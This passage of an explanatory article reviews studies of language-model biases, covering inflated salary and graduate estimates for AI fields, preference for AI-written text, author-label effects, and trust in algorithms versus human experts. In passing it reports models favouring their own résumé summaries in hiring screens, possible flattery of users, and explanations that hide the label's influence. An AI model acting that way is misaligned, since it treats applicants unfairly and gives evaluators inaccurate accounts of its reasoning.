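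All 11 models erred in the same direction. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 4.6 points, and by far the largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 18.9. Without DeepSeek, the average gap would be 6.4 points. Leaving out Qwen3.6 27B, which had sorted the titles, made almost no difference. The researchers don't treat this agreement as 11 separate confirmations.

Two matched jobs can still differ in ways that the matching misses. For example, one may be in San Francisco and the other in Fresno. To control for this, the researchers took the 495 matches that contained exactly one AI job and one non-AI job. Each model estimated the salary for every set of job details twice, once with the AI title and once with the non-AI title. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average.

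Some increase might be justified, because the AI jobs in these pairs did have higher recorded wages, by 2.66%. Suppose the non-AI job pays $100,000. The AI title takes the models' estimate to $110,170, while the records support only $102,660. Both percentages multiply the same starting wage, so the right way to compare them is to divide:

excess = 1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.0732

The models' response to an AI title is therefore 7.32% larger than the recorded difference. The swap replaces the entire title, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. For example, "Machine Learning Engineer" may also suggest more skill than "Programmer Analyst".

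### The wage in the records is a legal minimum

The salary result depends on whether 2.66% is a fair measure of how much more AI jobs pay, and there is good reason to doubt it. The study records the prevailing wage, which is only a minimum. An employer must pay an H-1B worker the higher of that wage and what it pays its own comparable staff.

The Department of Labor's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026), a rule proposed in March, describes how the wage floor is set. Employers may use several sources, including private surveys. The government's figures come from a large survey of employers and depend on the occupation, the area and the wage level. The four wage levels are at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of pay in the occupation. A job's title can influence which occupation code and wage level it gets, but Trabelsi and colleagues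 compared jobs with the same code and level.

Under this system, a machine-learning engineer and a payments engineer have the same prevailing wage if both count as software developers at the same level in the same city, even if one earns far more. The matching therefore removes most of any real pay difference between AI and non-AI jobs. The 2.66% gap that remains probably reflects differences in city, filing date or choice of survey.

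The prompt, however, asked the models for the yearly salary and didn't mention the prevailing wage. Suppose the two jobs from before both have a prevailing wage of $120,000, but employers actually pay $133,200 for the AI job and $124,200 for the other. A model that guessed both salaries correctly would appear to overestimate pay for the AI job by 7.5 percentage points more than for the other job. So accurate models could have produced the main salary result if employers pay about 7% extra for AI skills within the same occupation and level.

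Other signs also suggest that the floor is below actual pay. The Department of Labor considers the current levels too low and wants to raise them to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles. Its judgment isn't neutral, as the proposal follows a presidential proclamation accusing employers of exploiting the H-1B program. But the underlying survey also leaves out year-end bonuses, and because it combines three years of data, its figures will tend to lag where pay is rising quickly.

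The researchers could settle much of this without querying the models again. The Labor Department's files also contain the wage each employer offers; *H-1B Wage Analytics*, which analyzes the same kind of files, discards records in which the offered wage is less than half or more than five times the prevailing wage. Oddly, Trabelsi and colleagues kept only applications that state a single offered wage rather than a range, yet according to their appendix they used the prevailing wage as the outcome. If the appendix misstates the outcome and they used the offered wage, most of this objection disappears. Otherwise, they could repeat the analysis with the offered wage. For now, the experiment shows that models predict about 10% more pay for an AI title, but it doesn't establish whether that prediction is wrong.

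### Graduates of AI degree programs

A count of graduates is a better reference point than a figure required by a rule, because it records what happened. In the third experiment of the revised version, Trabelsi and colleagues used the number of people who completed each program at US colleges from 2022 to 2024. They compared AI programs with 15 other kinds of computing program, including computer science, information technology and cybersecurity. They matched programs on year, type of credential, the previous year's number of graduates, and the college's type, size and region. This gave 304 yearly counts for AI programs and 304 for the others. They gave the models the previous year's number and asked them to estimate the current year's.

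About a third of the programs (209 of 608) had no graduates at all that year, and a percentage error is impossible to calculate when the true number is zero. The researchers therefore added one to both numbers:

ratio = (1 + estimate) / (1 + actual number)

This ratio was 28.47% higher for AI programs than for matched computing programs, with a confidence interval of 12.8% to 46.3%.

The lean can amount to very few people. Suppose a model estimates the number of graduates from ordinary computing programs exactly right. With a ratio of 1.2847, it would estimate 4.1 graduates for an AI program that has three, or about one too many. It would estimate 64.5 for an AI program that has 50, and about 0.3 for one that has none.

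Many AI programs are also new. Among the programs eligible for matching, 27% of the AI entries had no record for the previous year, compared with 7% of the others. A new degree may take years to produce its first graduates, and a model that doesn't account for this will overestimate new programs in any subject. When the researchers kept only programs with a record from the previous year, the lean fell by about half, to 14.57%, and the lower end of the confidence interval fell almost to zero. When they compared programs within the same college, the lean was 32.56%, but there were only 58 programs on each side and the interval ran from 0.2% to 75.3%.

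The lean also depends heavily on the year and the model. It was 54% in 2024, but in 2022 and 2023 it was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 overestimated the number of graduates from AI programs by 92% relative to other programs, and Mistral Medium 3.5 by 74%, while the estimates for five of the 11 models could be due to chance. Without Claude and Mistral, the overall figure drops to 18.84%. Models probably expect too many graduates from AI programs, but 28% is likely too high for established programs.

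The researchers also use this experiment to answer the objection that the models favor technology in general. If that explained the lean, it should shrink as the comparison programs get closer to AI, but it doesn't. The lean is 28% against all 15 kinds of program, 37% against general computing programs and 39% against computer science alone, although the last figure comes from only 84 yearly counts and could be anywhere from 5% to 83%.

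That is a reasonable answer to the objection that models simply favor computing. It is less convincing against the possibility that they overestimate any subject that is new and much discussed. Computer science resembles AI in content, but it has been an ordinary degree for decades. Cybersecurity, a quarter of the comparison group, has had its own wave of publicity, but the group doesn't include data science. Only a comparison with other young technologies, such as quantum computing, could rule out a general lean toward new subjects.

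Nor does overestimating the number of graduates amount to approval. It suggests that the models think AI is bigger than it is.

### Commercial and open-weight models

In January, Trabelsi and colleagues reported that commercial models leaned toward AI more than open-weight ones did. They suggested that companies' post-training might reward answers that present AI as a safe, modern choice, though they also mentioned differences in training data. Their finding would have supported the student in Skopje who thought the same, but the newer results don't confirm it. The revised numbers in the table are averages of individual models' results, except for the title swap, for which the researchers give group figures.

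| Measure | January: commercial | January: open-weight | Revised: commercial | Revised: open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that include AI | 88% | 75% | 78% | 74% |
| Extra overestimate of AI pay (percentage points) | 10.3 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Effect of an AI job title on estimated pay | – | – | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Extra overestimate of AI graduates | – | – | 31% | 31% |

The salary rows aren't strictly comparable, because the January version didn't match jobs on wage level and used a different mix of models. DeepSeek's unusually large error raises the revised open-weight figure for pay, which would be 6.0 without DeepSeek. But no measure in the revised version shows a clear gap between the two groups.

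Much of the change in the lists comes from one company. Grok 4.1 Fast put AI in about 97% of its lists in January, more than any other commercial model. Grok 4.3 included it in 65%, fewer than any other commercial model in the revised version. Gemini's share rose from about 77% to 82%. Both companies had as much to gain from enthusiasm about AI as before, so their commercial interests can't explain why Grok's share fell and Gemini's rose.

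## Judging work by people and work by AI

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to grade essays, rank job applications and score other models' answers, and some of that work is written by people and some by AI. Two kinds of experiment test which a model favors. In a blind test, the model compares a person's text with an AI's without knowing who wrote either, so any preference must come from the texts. Models tend to prefer the AI's text in these tests. A label test keeps the text the same and changes only the named author, and models tend to rate the text higher when it is attributed to a person.

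### Blind tests

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of texts describing the same film, scientific paper or product from an online shop. In each pair, a person had written one text and a model had written the other. Each of the five models had to recommend one of the two. For comparison, 13 research assistants chose between pairs without knowing which text came from an AI.

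| What the texts described | AI author | Human raters chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of human raters. They argue that if GPT-4's product descriptions were better, people should have preferred them too, but people mostly chose the human ones. The argument is weaker for papers and films, where the raters also preferred GPT-4's texts, so part of the models' preference may reflect quality. Only about six people rated each kind of text. They could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose, which may have lowered the human raters' percentages,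 depending on how the researchers counted those answers. The film summaries also differ in more than style, because the models wrote theirs from the title and year alone.

Some models tend to pick whichever text comes first, as GPT-4 did in 73% of its film choices. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that this habit wouldn't favor the human or the AI text, but it still makes a preference for either one look weaker. In their example, a model automatically picks the first text 80% of the time and picks the AI text in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. It therefore chooses the AI text in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of cases and appears almost indifferent.

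*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a blind test using about 2,200 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Nine models each wrote a new summary for the top of every résumé, then chose between their own summary and the person's. The conference abstract reports self-preference of 68% to 92%. The later, fuller version reports 67% to 82% for the larger models, after controlling for features of the writing such as length, vocabulary and tone.

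Each percentage is the difference between two choice rates, so a model with a score of 82% picks its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9% of the time. Better writing doesn't seem to fully explain this preference. Human annotators compared some of the pairs, and the three models tested this way chose their own summaries even in cases where the annotators preferred the person's. That check was small, though, with three annotators per model and 30 pairs each.

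### Why a model might prefer AI text without favoring AI

GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, which doesn't fit the loyalty that the term "self-preference" suggests. Similar training could explain this result without the judge having any view about AI. Post-training pushes a model toward a certain style, which is usually tidy, complete and confident. The model writes in that style and probably applies much the same standard when it judges other texts. Because developers train their models in similar ways, one model's text will often meet another model's standard.

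Laurito and colleagues also raise the possibility that models mark down text for signs of the writer's background, such as dialect. These signs appear in some human writing but are rare in AI text. If models do this, the apparent bias against humans would partly be a familiar prejudice against some groups of people.

In one of the résumé experiments, the researchers told the judging models to focus on quality and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written each summary. Self-preference fell from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 79% to 30% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Xu and colleagues see this as support for the idea that models recognize their own writing and favor it. But the instruction also mentions AI authorship, which the original prompt didn't, so it may have led the models to mark down the more polished summary as likely AI-written. A fair test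 would compare it with an instruction to focus on quality that doesn't mention AI.

### When only the named author changes

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, combined the two designs. They used 30 pieces, in English translation, from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each piece, and 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the named style. One group of people saw no labels, another saw the correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. The models judged under all three conditions.

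The label effect is the difference between two choice rates for the same text:

label effect = share choosing the AI text under an AI label − share choosing it under a human label

For the 13 models this is 29.8 − 64.1 = −34.3 percentage points, and for the people it is 47.8 − 61.5 = −13.7. A negative number means that the AI label hurts. (Haverals and Martin subtract the other way round, so their numbers are positive.)

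| Judges | AI text labeled as AI | No labels | AI text labeled as human | Label effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's texts | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% | −13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% | −34.3 |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 39.9% | 54.5% | 65.7% | −25.8 |

The 34.3-point figure includes more than the effect of putting an AI label on GPT-4's text, because swapping the labels also puts the AI label on Queneau's text. With correct labels, the AI text did 19.6 points worse among the models and 7.5 points worse among the people than it did with no labels. Those drops could reflect a penalty for the AI text, a bonus for the human text, or both.

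The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which each of 14 models wrote its own version of all 30 exercises and judged every version. The results rule out the explanation that models merely dislike GPT-4's writing. The same judges also showed both leans, choosing the AI text slightly more than half of the time without labels but only 40% of the time with correct labels. The effect varied a lot between pairs of judge and author. In the most extreme pair, the AI label lowered the rate at which the judge chose the AI text by 70 points, while in a few pairs it raised the rate by up to 6.7 points.

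The original labels weren't evenly matched. One read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and the other named Queneau and the translator. Queneau invented these exercises, so a judge deciding which text fits the style has good reason to trust his name. So Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. Both times, the effect was about as large as with the original labels.

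The models' explanations changed along with the labels. For the Cockney exercise, they chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs under the AI label and in 35 of 39 under the human label. Mistral Medium 3 dismissed it as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was labeled as AI and found it "more natural and less forced" when it was labeled as human. Either explanation, read alone, would probably seem reasonable and give no hint that the label had played a part. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also reports that labels changed models' decisions, though the models rarely or never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices. The models it tested favored sources labeled as experts most, followed by humans, AI and, last, sources labeled as unknown.

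### Trust in medical answers

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same two leans beyond literary taste, with health information and newer models. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated how trustworthy they found answers written by professionals and answers written by GPT-4o. Each answer was shown under both a human and an AI label. All eight models gave higher ratings under the human label, although a few of the differences could be due to chance. All eight also gave higher ratings to the answers that GPT-4o had actually written.

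Forty people rated some of the same material on a scale from 1 to 5 and showed both effects too.

| Actual author | Labeled as human | Labeled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

With honest labels, GPT-4o's answers scored 3.78 and the professionals' scored 3.67. The AI label lowered the score of GPT-4o's answers by 0.14 points, but people liked the answers enough that they still scored higher. In the second Queneau experiment, honest labels turned the models' small preference for AI text into a clear preference for the human text. Whether judges prefer AI text under honest labels therefore depends on whether their preference for the text itself is larger than the effect of the label, and that can differ between tasks and judges.

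Sun and colleagues also measured the weight, called attention, that six open-weight models gave to each part of the prompt when choosing a score. Per word fragment, the label received more attention than the answer, and the human label received more than the AI label. But a meaningless placeholder where the author's identity would go drew more attention than either real label, so the attention results don't establish that the models trust the human label more, or that they go by the label and skim the text.

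A second, more informative measurement shows how undecided the model was about each rating, based on how evenly it spread its probability over the five possible scores. The models were most undecided under the AI label, and about equally undecided under the human label and the placeholder. This hints that mentioning AI makes the models less sure of their ratings, and that what they assume by default is closer to a human author.

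### Why the penalty is sometimes close to zero

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) is the largest study and found the smallest effect. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the statement had no named author, and in others the prompt attributed it to "a person", to a person from a particular country, or to a language model.

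| Judge | Change when the author is a language model, compared with no author |
|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.85 points |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 points |
| Grok 2 | −0.34 points |
| OpenAI o3-mini | +0.60 points |

These figures are points out of 100. Naming "a person" as the author also slightly lowered the first three models' agreement, so the label effect, meaning the difference between the AI and human labels, is even smaller. For o3-mini, naming a person raised agreement by 0.67 points, which leaves a label effect of −0.07. In the University of Zurich's press summary, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale says the result suggests "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong phrase for an effect of less than one point. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18 points, over ten times as much as attributing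 them to a language model.

An effect of under one point and an effect of 34 points can be compatible, because Germani and Spitale measured scores while Haverals and Martin measured choices. Suppose a model gives two passages 80.5 and 80 out of 100. Taking one point off the first for its AI label barely changes its score but reverses the choice. If many pairs are that close, a tiny penalty can move the choice rate by tens of points. The author's identity also had little room to affect the scores in Germani and Spitale's study, because the models agreed almost completely with the statements when no author was named, and attributing a claim about lockdowns to an AI doesn't make it less true.

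The task also matters. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate how logical comments on news articles were. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI or both, and some people saw no label. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label, and no difference between labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

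This study and the one on health answers both used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that a fallacy is visible in the comment itself, while a reader who can't check a medical claim has to rely partly on who made it. If so, the label effect should be largest where quality is hard to judge.

One of Queneau's exercises looks like a counterexample, but its rule, which bans the letter "e", was probably much harder for the models to check than for a person. Language models have often been poor at handling individual letters. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times, yet some of the models praised it for leaving out every "e". The models chose that version in 29% of runs under the AI label and 64% under the human label. People, by contrast, chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the AI label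 (39%), though only about 30 people judged it in each condition.

"AI penalty" may be the wrong name for some of these effects. In Nahar and colleagues' study, people gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 out of 5 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. The human label therefore gave bad reasoning an undeserved boost, while the AI label didn't lower its ratings compared with no label. Comments without a fallacy scored about the same under every label.

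### What each design can tell us

Preferring AI text is compatible with marking down text labeled as AI-written, because a judge can favor a style of writing and still rate the author it associates with that style poorly. Similarly, wine drinkers may prefer a cheap wine until they see its price.

Label tests come closer to measuring an attitude toward AI, because only the label changes, but the attitude they measure is narrow. A model that trusts a medical answer less when it is labeled as AI-written may expect such answers to contain more mistakes, rightly or wrongly, without objecting to the technology. Its trust in AI-written text may also differ from its trust in an algorithm to make decisions.

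A label can also change the question that the model answers. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favor of Taiwan's sovereignty 85 out of 100 when the author was labeled "a person" and 0 when the label was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have rated how well the statement fit its supposed author instead of how much the model agreed with it. AI labels could have a similar effect. If a model is told that an AI wrote a passage in Cockney, it may consider whether an AI can have an authentic accent.

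Blind tests usually matter more in practice, since most text arrives without a reliable label. In simulated hiring rounds across 24 occupations, candidates whose résumé summary came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than candidates with a human-written one. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. An applicant who writes well but doesn't use AI would be at a disadvantage here even if the screening model's answers to direct questions favored human writing.

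Labels may become more important because European disclosure rules will put them on more AI text. A model that reads an honest AI label may underrate a good answer, and anyone willing to lie can raise a weak text's score by claiming that a person wrote it. Sun and colleagues recommend hiding the author from models used as judges. This removes the label effect but not the preference for AI text. An employer who hides the labels to be fair to applicants who used AI could therefore be less fair to those who didn't.

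### Whether models learned the penalty from people

People and models usually lean in the same direction when they see a label, so models may have learned this from people. Haverals and Martin think models absorbed a cultural bias against machine creativity during training. Sun and colleagues suggest more cautiously that training on human preferences could pass on the habit of trusting a human name.

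The second route seems less likely to explain the penalty. In preference training, people usually compare two answers from models without "human" or "AI" labels, so they have little opportunity to teach a model to mark down the AI label. They can easily teach it which style they like, which would fit the blind results, especially since when the label played no part, people also somewhat preferred the AI versions in the Queneau experiment and GPT-4o's answers in the health study. The label penalty could instead come from pretraining, where a model reads a lot of commentary about AI writing, some of it from years when that writing was bad.

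The detailed results also don't look like a simple copy of human judgment. On the Queneau texts, the label effect was 2.5 times as large for the models as for people. It was 67 points for the models and 12 for people on the Cockney exercise, but 8 for the models and 21 for people on an exercise called "Feminine". On the exercise without the letter "e", the two groups moved in opposite directions. Each of these comparisons uses roughly 30 to 40 answers per condition, so the exact figures are unreliable. But in the much larger study of fallacies, people followed the label and the models hardly did.

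A better guess may be that models learned from what people write about AI texts rather than from how people judge them. Someone who posts an opinion on AI poetry is likely to have a stronger view than someone who has to choose between two poems. Testing the same model before and after post-training would help settle this. If the pretrained version already shows the label effect, the effect can't have started with preference training.

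## Choosing between a human expert and an algorithm

A language model that helps run a hospital may have to choose between a cardiologist's prediction about a patient and a risk-scoring program's. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested how eight models make this kind of choice. The models expressed more trust in human experts when asked directly, but most of them favored the algorithm when shown track records and asked to bet, even where the human had done much better.

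In this research, an algorithm can be any formula or program that makes predictions, even a simple statistical model. A language model that favors algorithms therefore doesn't necessarily favor AI.

### Algorithm aversion in people

Both tests come from earlier research on people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their program. Participants then chose whether a human's forecasts (usually their own) or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the students, and over 90% more in a second task about airline traffic. Yet people who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true of the 741 people who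 watched both forecasters, even though 610 of them saw the model do better.

The aversion was mainly a reaction to seeing errors. Participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) also treats aversion after an error as a separate finding, and argues that people can prefer an algorithm's judgment. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that presenting a task as more objective raises their trust. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a review of 163 studies in which the choice between AI and humans depended on how capable the AI seemed and whether the decision called for personal treatment. A language model that had simply learned human attitudes would therefore not lean the same way on every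 task.

### What the models said

In their first test, Bo and colleagues used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families available in mid-2024: GPT, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3. Each model rated its trust in a human expert and in "an algorithm" from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, most of them from Castelo and colleagues' research. Each task had a fitting expert, such as a pilot for flying a plane or a radio DJ for recommending music. The models answered 100 times per task, with no information about how well the expert or the algorithm performed.

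All eight models rated the human expert higher than the algorithm on average. The gap ranged from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for Llama 3 70B. It averaged 15.68 points for the larger models and 21.16 for the smaller ones. Five of the eight favored the human on every task, whereas people in the original research did so on 77% of tasks. The models also tended to show the largest gaps on the same tasks as people.

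Unlike wage estimates, these ratings can't be checked for accuracy, because there is no record of how much trust "an algorithm" deserves. The comparison was also uneven, since it set a trained professional against a program of unknown quality. Someone boarding a plane would reasonably trust "a pilot" over "an algorithm" without disliking automation. Bo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two other descriptions. Describing the program as an "expert algorithm", such as an autonomous driving algorithm for driving a car, narrowed the gap, while describing it as an "LLM agent" (a language model that carries out tasks) widened it. The human still received higher trust ratings in both versions.

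So the uneven descriptions caused only part of the gap. The models also gave less trust to the "LLM agent", the description closest to themselves, which makes simple loyalty to AI an unlikely explanation. This result is consistent with the lower scores that models often give to text labeled as AI-written.

### What the models bet on

The second test covered six prediction tasks: heart disease, repeat offending, student performance, air traffic, romantic partners and film ratings. Each prompt listed ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, next to the actual outcomes. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right.

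The human was the stronger predictor in half the trials, so a perfect bettor would choose each side 50% of the time. The models chose the algorithm in 69.9% of trials on student performance and 69.6% of trials on repeat offending. The lean was smallest for heart disease, where the models bet on the algorithm in 52.8% of trials, bet on the cardiologist in 34.6% and made no choice in the rest.

Eight models and six tasks made 48 combinations. In 35 of them, the model was significantly more likely to spot the stronger predictor when that was the algorithm rather than the human expert. The reverse was true in three, and the other ten showed no significant difference. Claude 3 Haiku was 66 times as likely to identify the better predictor of repeat offending when that was the algorithm as when it was the probation officer. The exceptions to the pattern were GPT-4 Turbo, which usually picked the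 stronger predictor whether it was the human or the algorithm, and Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to bet at random.

The layout of the prompt doesn't explain the lean. When Bo and colleagues used the same format for two algorithms with neutral names, the models showed no consistent preference for either. But the sample prompt for the main test begins "We've built an algorithm and asked a cardiologist", which presents the user as the algorithm's creator. Assistants often flatter their users, so the models may have placed some of their bets on the algorithm to please the user. Rewording the prompt so that the user didn't build the algorithm would test this.

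### Whether prior knowledge excuses the bets

A model might have good reason to expect algorithms to do better. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms beat human forecasters by about 10% on average. Ten predictions are also a short record, so a sensible bettor would combine them with what it already believed:

new odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose the human got nine predictions right and the algorithm got five, and the model knows that one of them is a 90% predictor and the other a 50% predictor. The strength of the evidence then follows in three steps:

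1. If the human is the 90% predictor, the probability of these two records is (0.9⁹ × 0.1) × 0.5¹⁰.
2. If the algorithm is the 90% predictor, the probability is 0.5¹⁰ × (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵).
3. Dividing the first by the second leaves 0.9⁴ / 0.1⁴ = 9⁴ = 6,561.

The evidence favors the human by 6,561 to 1. For the model to bet on the algorithm anyway, its prior probability that the algorithm was the better predictor would have had to be above 99.98%. The records may not always have been this lopsided. In the sample prompt, the weaker predictor got six right instead of five, which would reduce the ratio to 729 to 1.

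However, nobody told the models that the accuracies were 90% and 50%. A model could have put the algorithm's poor record down to bad luck, which gives it a better excuse. Suppose it expects algorithms to be right 80% of the time and experts 70%, and holds those expectations as firmly as if it had already seen *n* predictions from each. After the ten new ones, its estimates are:

algorithm = (0.8*n* + 5) / (*n* + 10)

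human = (0.7*n* + 9) / (*n* + 10)

The algorithm comes out ahead only if 0.1*n* is greater than 4, so *n* must be above 40. That much confidence might be reasonable for a well-tested medical product but is hard to justify for an algorithm the model knows nothing about. The first test weakens the excuse further, because if the trust ratings reflect what the models expected before seeing any records, the models expected the human to do better.

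More likely, many of these models were bad at comparing the two lists and fell back on a default. According to the researchers' regression, when the human was stronger, the smaller models picked the human only about 31% of the time on a typical task. Random guessing would have given 50%, so poor counting alone can't explain the result.

### Comparing what models say with what they choose

The distinction between stated and revealed preferences comes from economics. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies it to language models by comparing the principles they state in general terms with their decisions in concrete situations. Bo and colleagues measured the gap with a ratio:

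ratio = how often the model rates the human higher / how often it bets on the human

The ratio was above 1 for all eight models, with a median of 2.62. But a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show a contradiction. A perfect bettor would choose the human half the time, and if it also rated the human higher every time, its ratio would be 1 / 0.5 = 2. Only a ratio above 2 shows that a model bet on the human too rarely, and at least half of the models had a ratio that high.

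The researchers acknowledge that the two tests differ in more than whether they measure stated or revealed preferences. Models rate a whole list of tasks without seeing track records in one test, and make a single bet after seeing ten predictions from each side in the other. The change in direction could come from the records, the bet or the response format. Collecting trust ratings after showing the same records would help separate these explanations.

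People's ratings of an adviser also don't always match how they act on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT and others with another person. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy, but donations didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

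The chatbot's answers in that study also depended on the setting. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to it directly, it donated the full £97 in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Its direct answers were therefore a poor predictor of the advice it gave.

### The same tests on newer models

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests on six newer models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Llama 4. The newer models placed much better bets. The table shows how often a model would pick the stronger predictor on a typical task, calculated from the coefficients of the two regressions.

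| Models | When the human is stronger | When the algorithm is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

The newer models still did slightly better when the algorithm was stronger, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The test may also have become too easy to reveal much. If a model can reliably tell a 90% record from a 50% one, any lean will show up mainly in closer comparisons, such as seven correct predictions against six.

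The trust ratings changed direction. Averaged over all the tasks, only GPT-5 had a statistically significant gap, and it favored the algorithm. Yet all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. This can happen if a model usually rates the algorithm slightly higher but sometimes rates it much lower. For example, a model could put the algorithm 5 points ahead on 18 tasks and 10 points behind on the other nine, for an average gap of zero. However, the newer models tended to prefer humans on subjective tasks.

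As a result, the ratio of saying to choosing fell below 1 for all six models, though not significantly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. This reversal comes mostly from the ratings, because the newer models bet on the human close to half of the time, as they should, but rated the human higher less than half of the time.

Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favorable attitudes in recent training text could both have contributed, but they didn't test either. Better reasoning alone could explain the bets. The ratings might also reflect algorithms' improvement at many of these tasks between 2024 and 2026.

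The 2024 models therefore showed distrust of algorithms in their ratings but not in their bets, and by 2026 models no longer showed it in their ratings either. A claim about which way models lean needs to name the models and the kind of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly finds that the preferences models report for items at different prices depend on how the question is asked and which model answers it.

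Newer models don't always use a partner's track record well, either. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide when to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best available decision 99% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 81% of the time. A common mistake was checking work unnecessarily. The scenarios don't compare human partners with AI ones, so they measure skill rather than a preference for humans or AI.

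### Which human, and what else is at stake

Describing the human differently can also reverse the result. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions, then repeated the questions, adding that a human and another language model had given opposite answers. The models rarely changed their answers. The table shows whose answer they switched to when they did.

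| Type of question | Moved toward the human when it was an expert | Moved toward the human when it was a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 91% | 40% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgment | 81% | 28% |

The models mostly sided with a human expert over another language model, but with the language model over a friend. In a separate experiment, a group of nine friends influenced them about as much as a group of nine language models, while nine experts influenced them far more. Expertise seems to have mattered more than being human, though Bajaj and Tiganj didn't test this directly by including an "expert" language model. Human participants can be just as sensitive to how the human is described. An abstract listed on the bibliography site Grafiati reports experiments that produced both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation by changing only that description.

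A model may also choose a human for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 recent models to act as managers and assign projects to an employee or an AI system, telling them how much more accurate one side would be and how much the employee would enjoy the work. When people decided on projects labeled low-stakes, about 30 points of enjoyment (on a scale from −100 to 100) made up for 10 points of accuracy. For high-stakes projects, it took about 61 points.

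Most of the models changed their behavior with the stakes more sharply than people did. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave the employee's enjoyment more weight than people did, while at high stakes 19 gave it less. Five models never chose the less accurate side for the sake of enjoyment when the stakes were high. So a model that gives an employee a low-stakes project may be considering the employee's happiness, even if it expects the AI to do better work. A lean toward either side would be easiest to see in projects where the employee and the AI are equally accurate and the employee would enjoy the work as much as their usual tasks.

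## What the training text contains and what it does to a model

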